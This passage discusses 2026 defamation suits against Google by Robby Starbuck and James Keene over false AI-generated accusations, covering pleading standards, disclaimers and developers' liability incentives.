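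In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google to proceed. He alleges that Google's AI products falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, citing invented sources, and kept doing so after he complained. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, stresses that a legal complaint in Delaware need only describe a claim that could possibly succeed. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he will have to meet the *Sullivan* standard of knowing or reckless falsehood. It may help that he alerted Google to the problem. His claim that 2,843,917 people saw the falsehoods is weaker, because the figure came from the chatbot.

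James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois. He says an Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that the false statements continued until late that month (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). He has not yet proved his claims, but if they are true, Google attached Wikipedia's reputation to a statement that Wikipedia's editors never wrote.

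Google had argued in January that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take Overviews as fact (Law360's *Google* (2026)). That may be a good legal defence, but a source that tells people not to take its statements as fact isn't vouching for them, so the resident should give them little weight.

An AI developer may have more to lose than a newspaper when its assistant accuses a named person who has already complained, because the developer is rich and the assistant can repeat the accusation to millions of people. For most other mistakes, such as wrongly saying that water is safe to drink, the developer probably has less to lose than a newspaper, because defamation law doesn't apply and the developer may never hear of the mistake.
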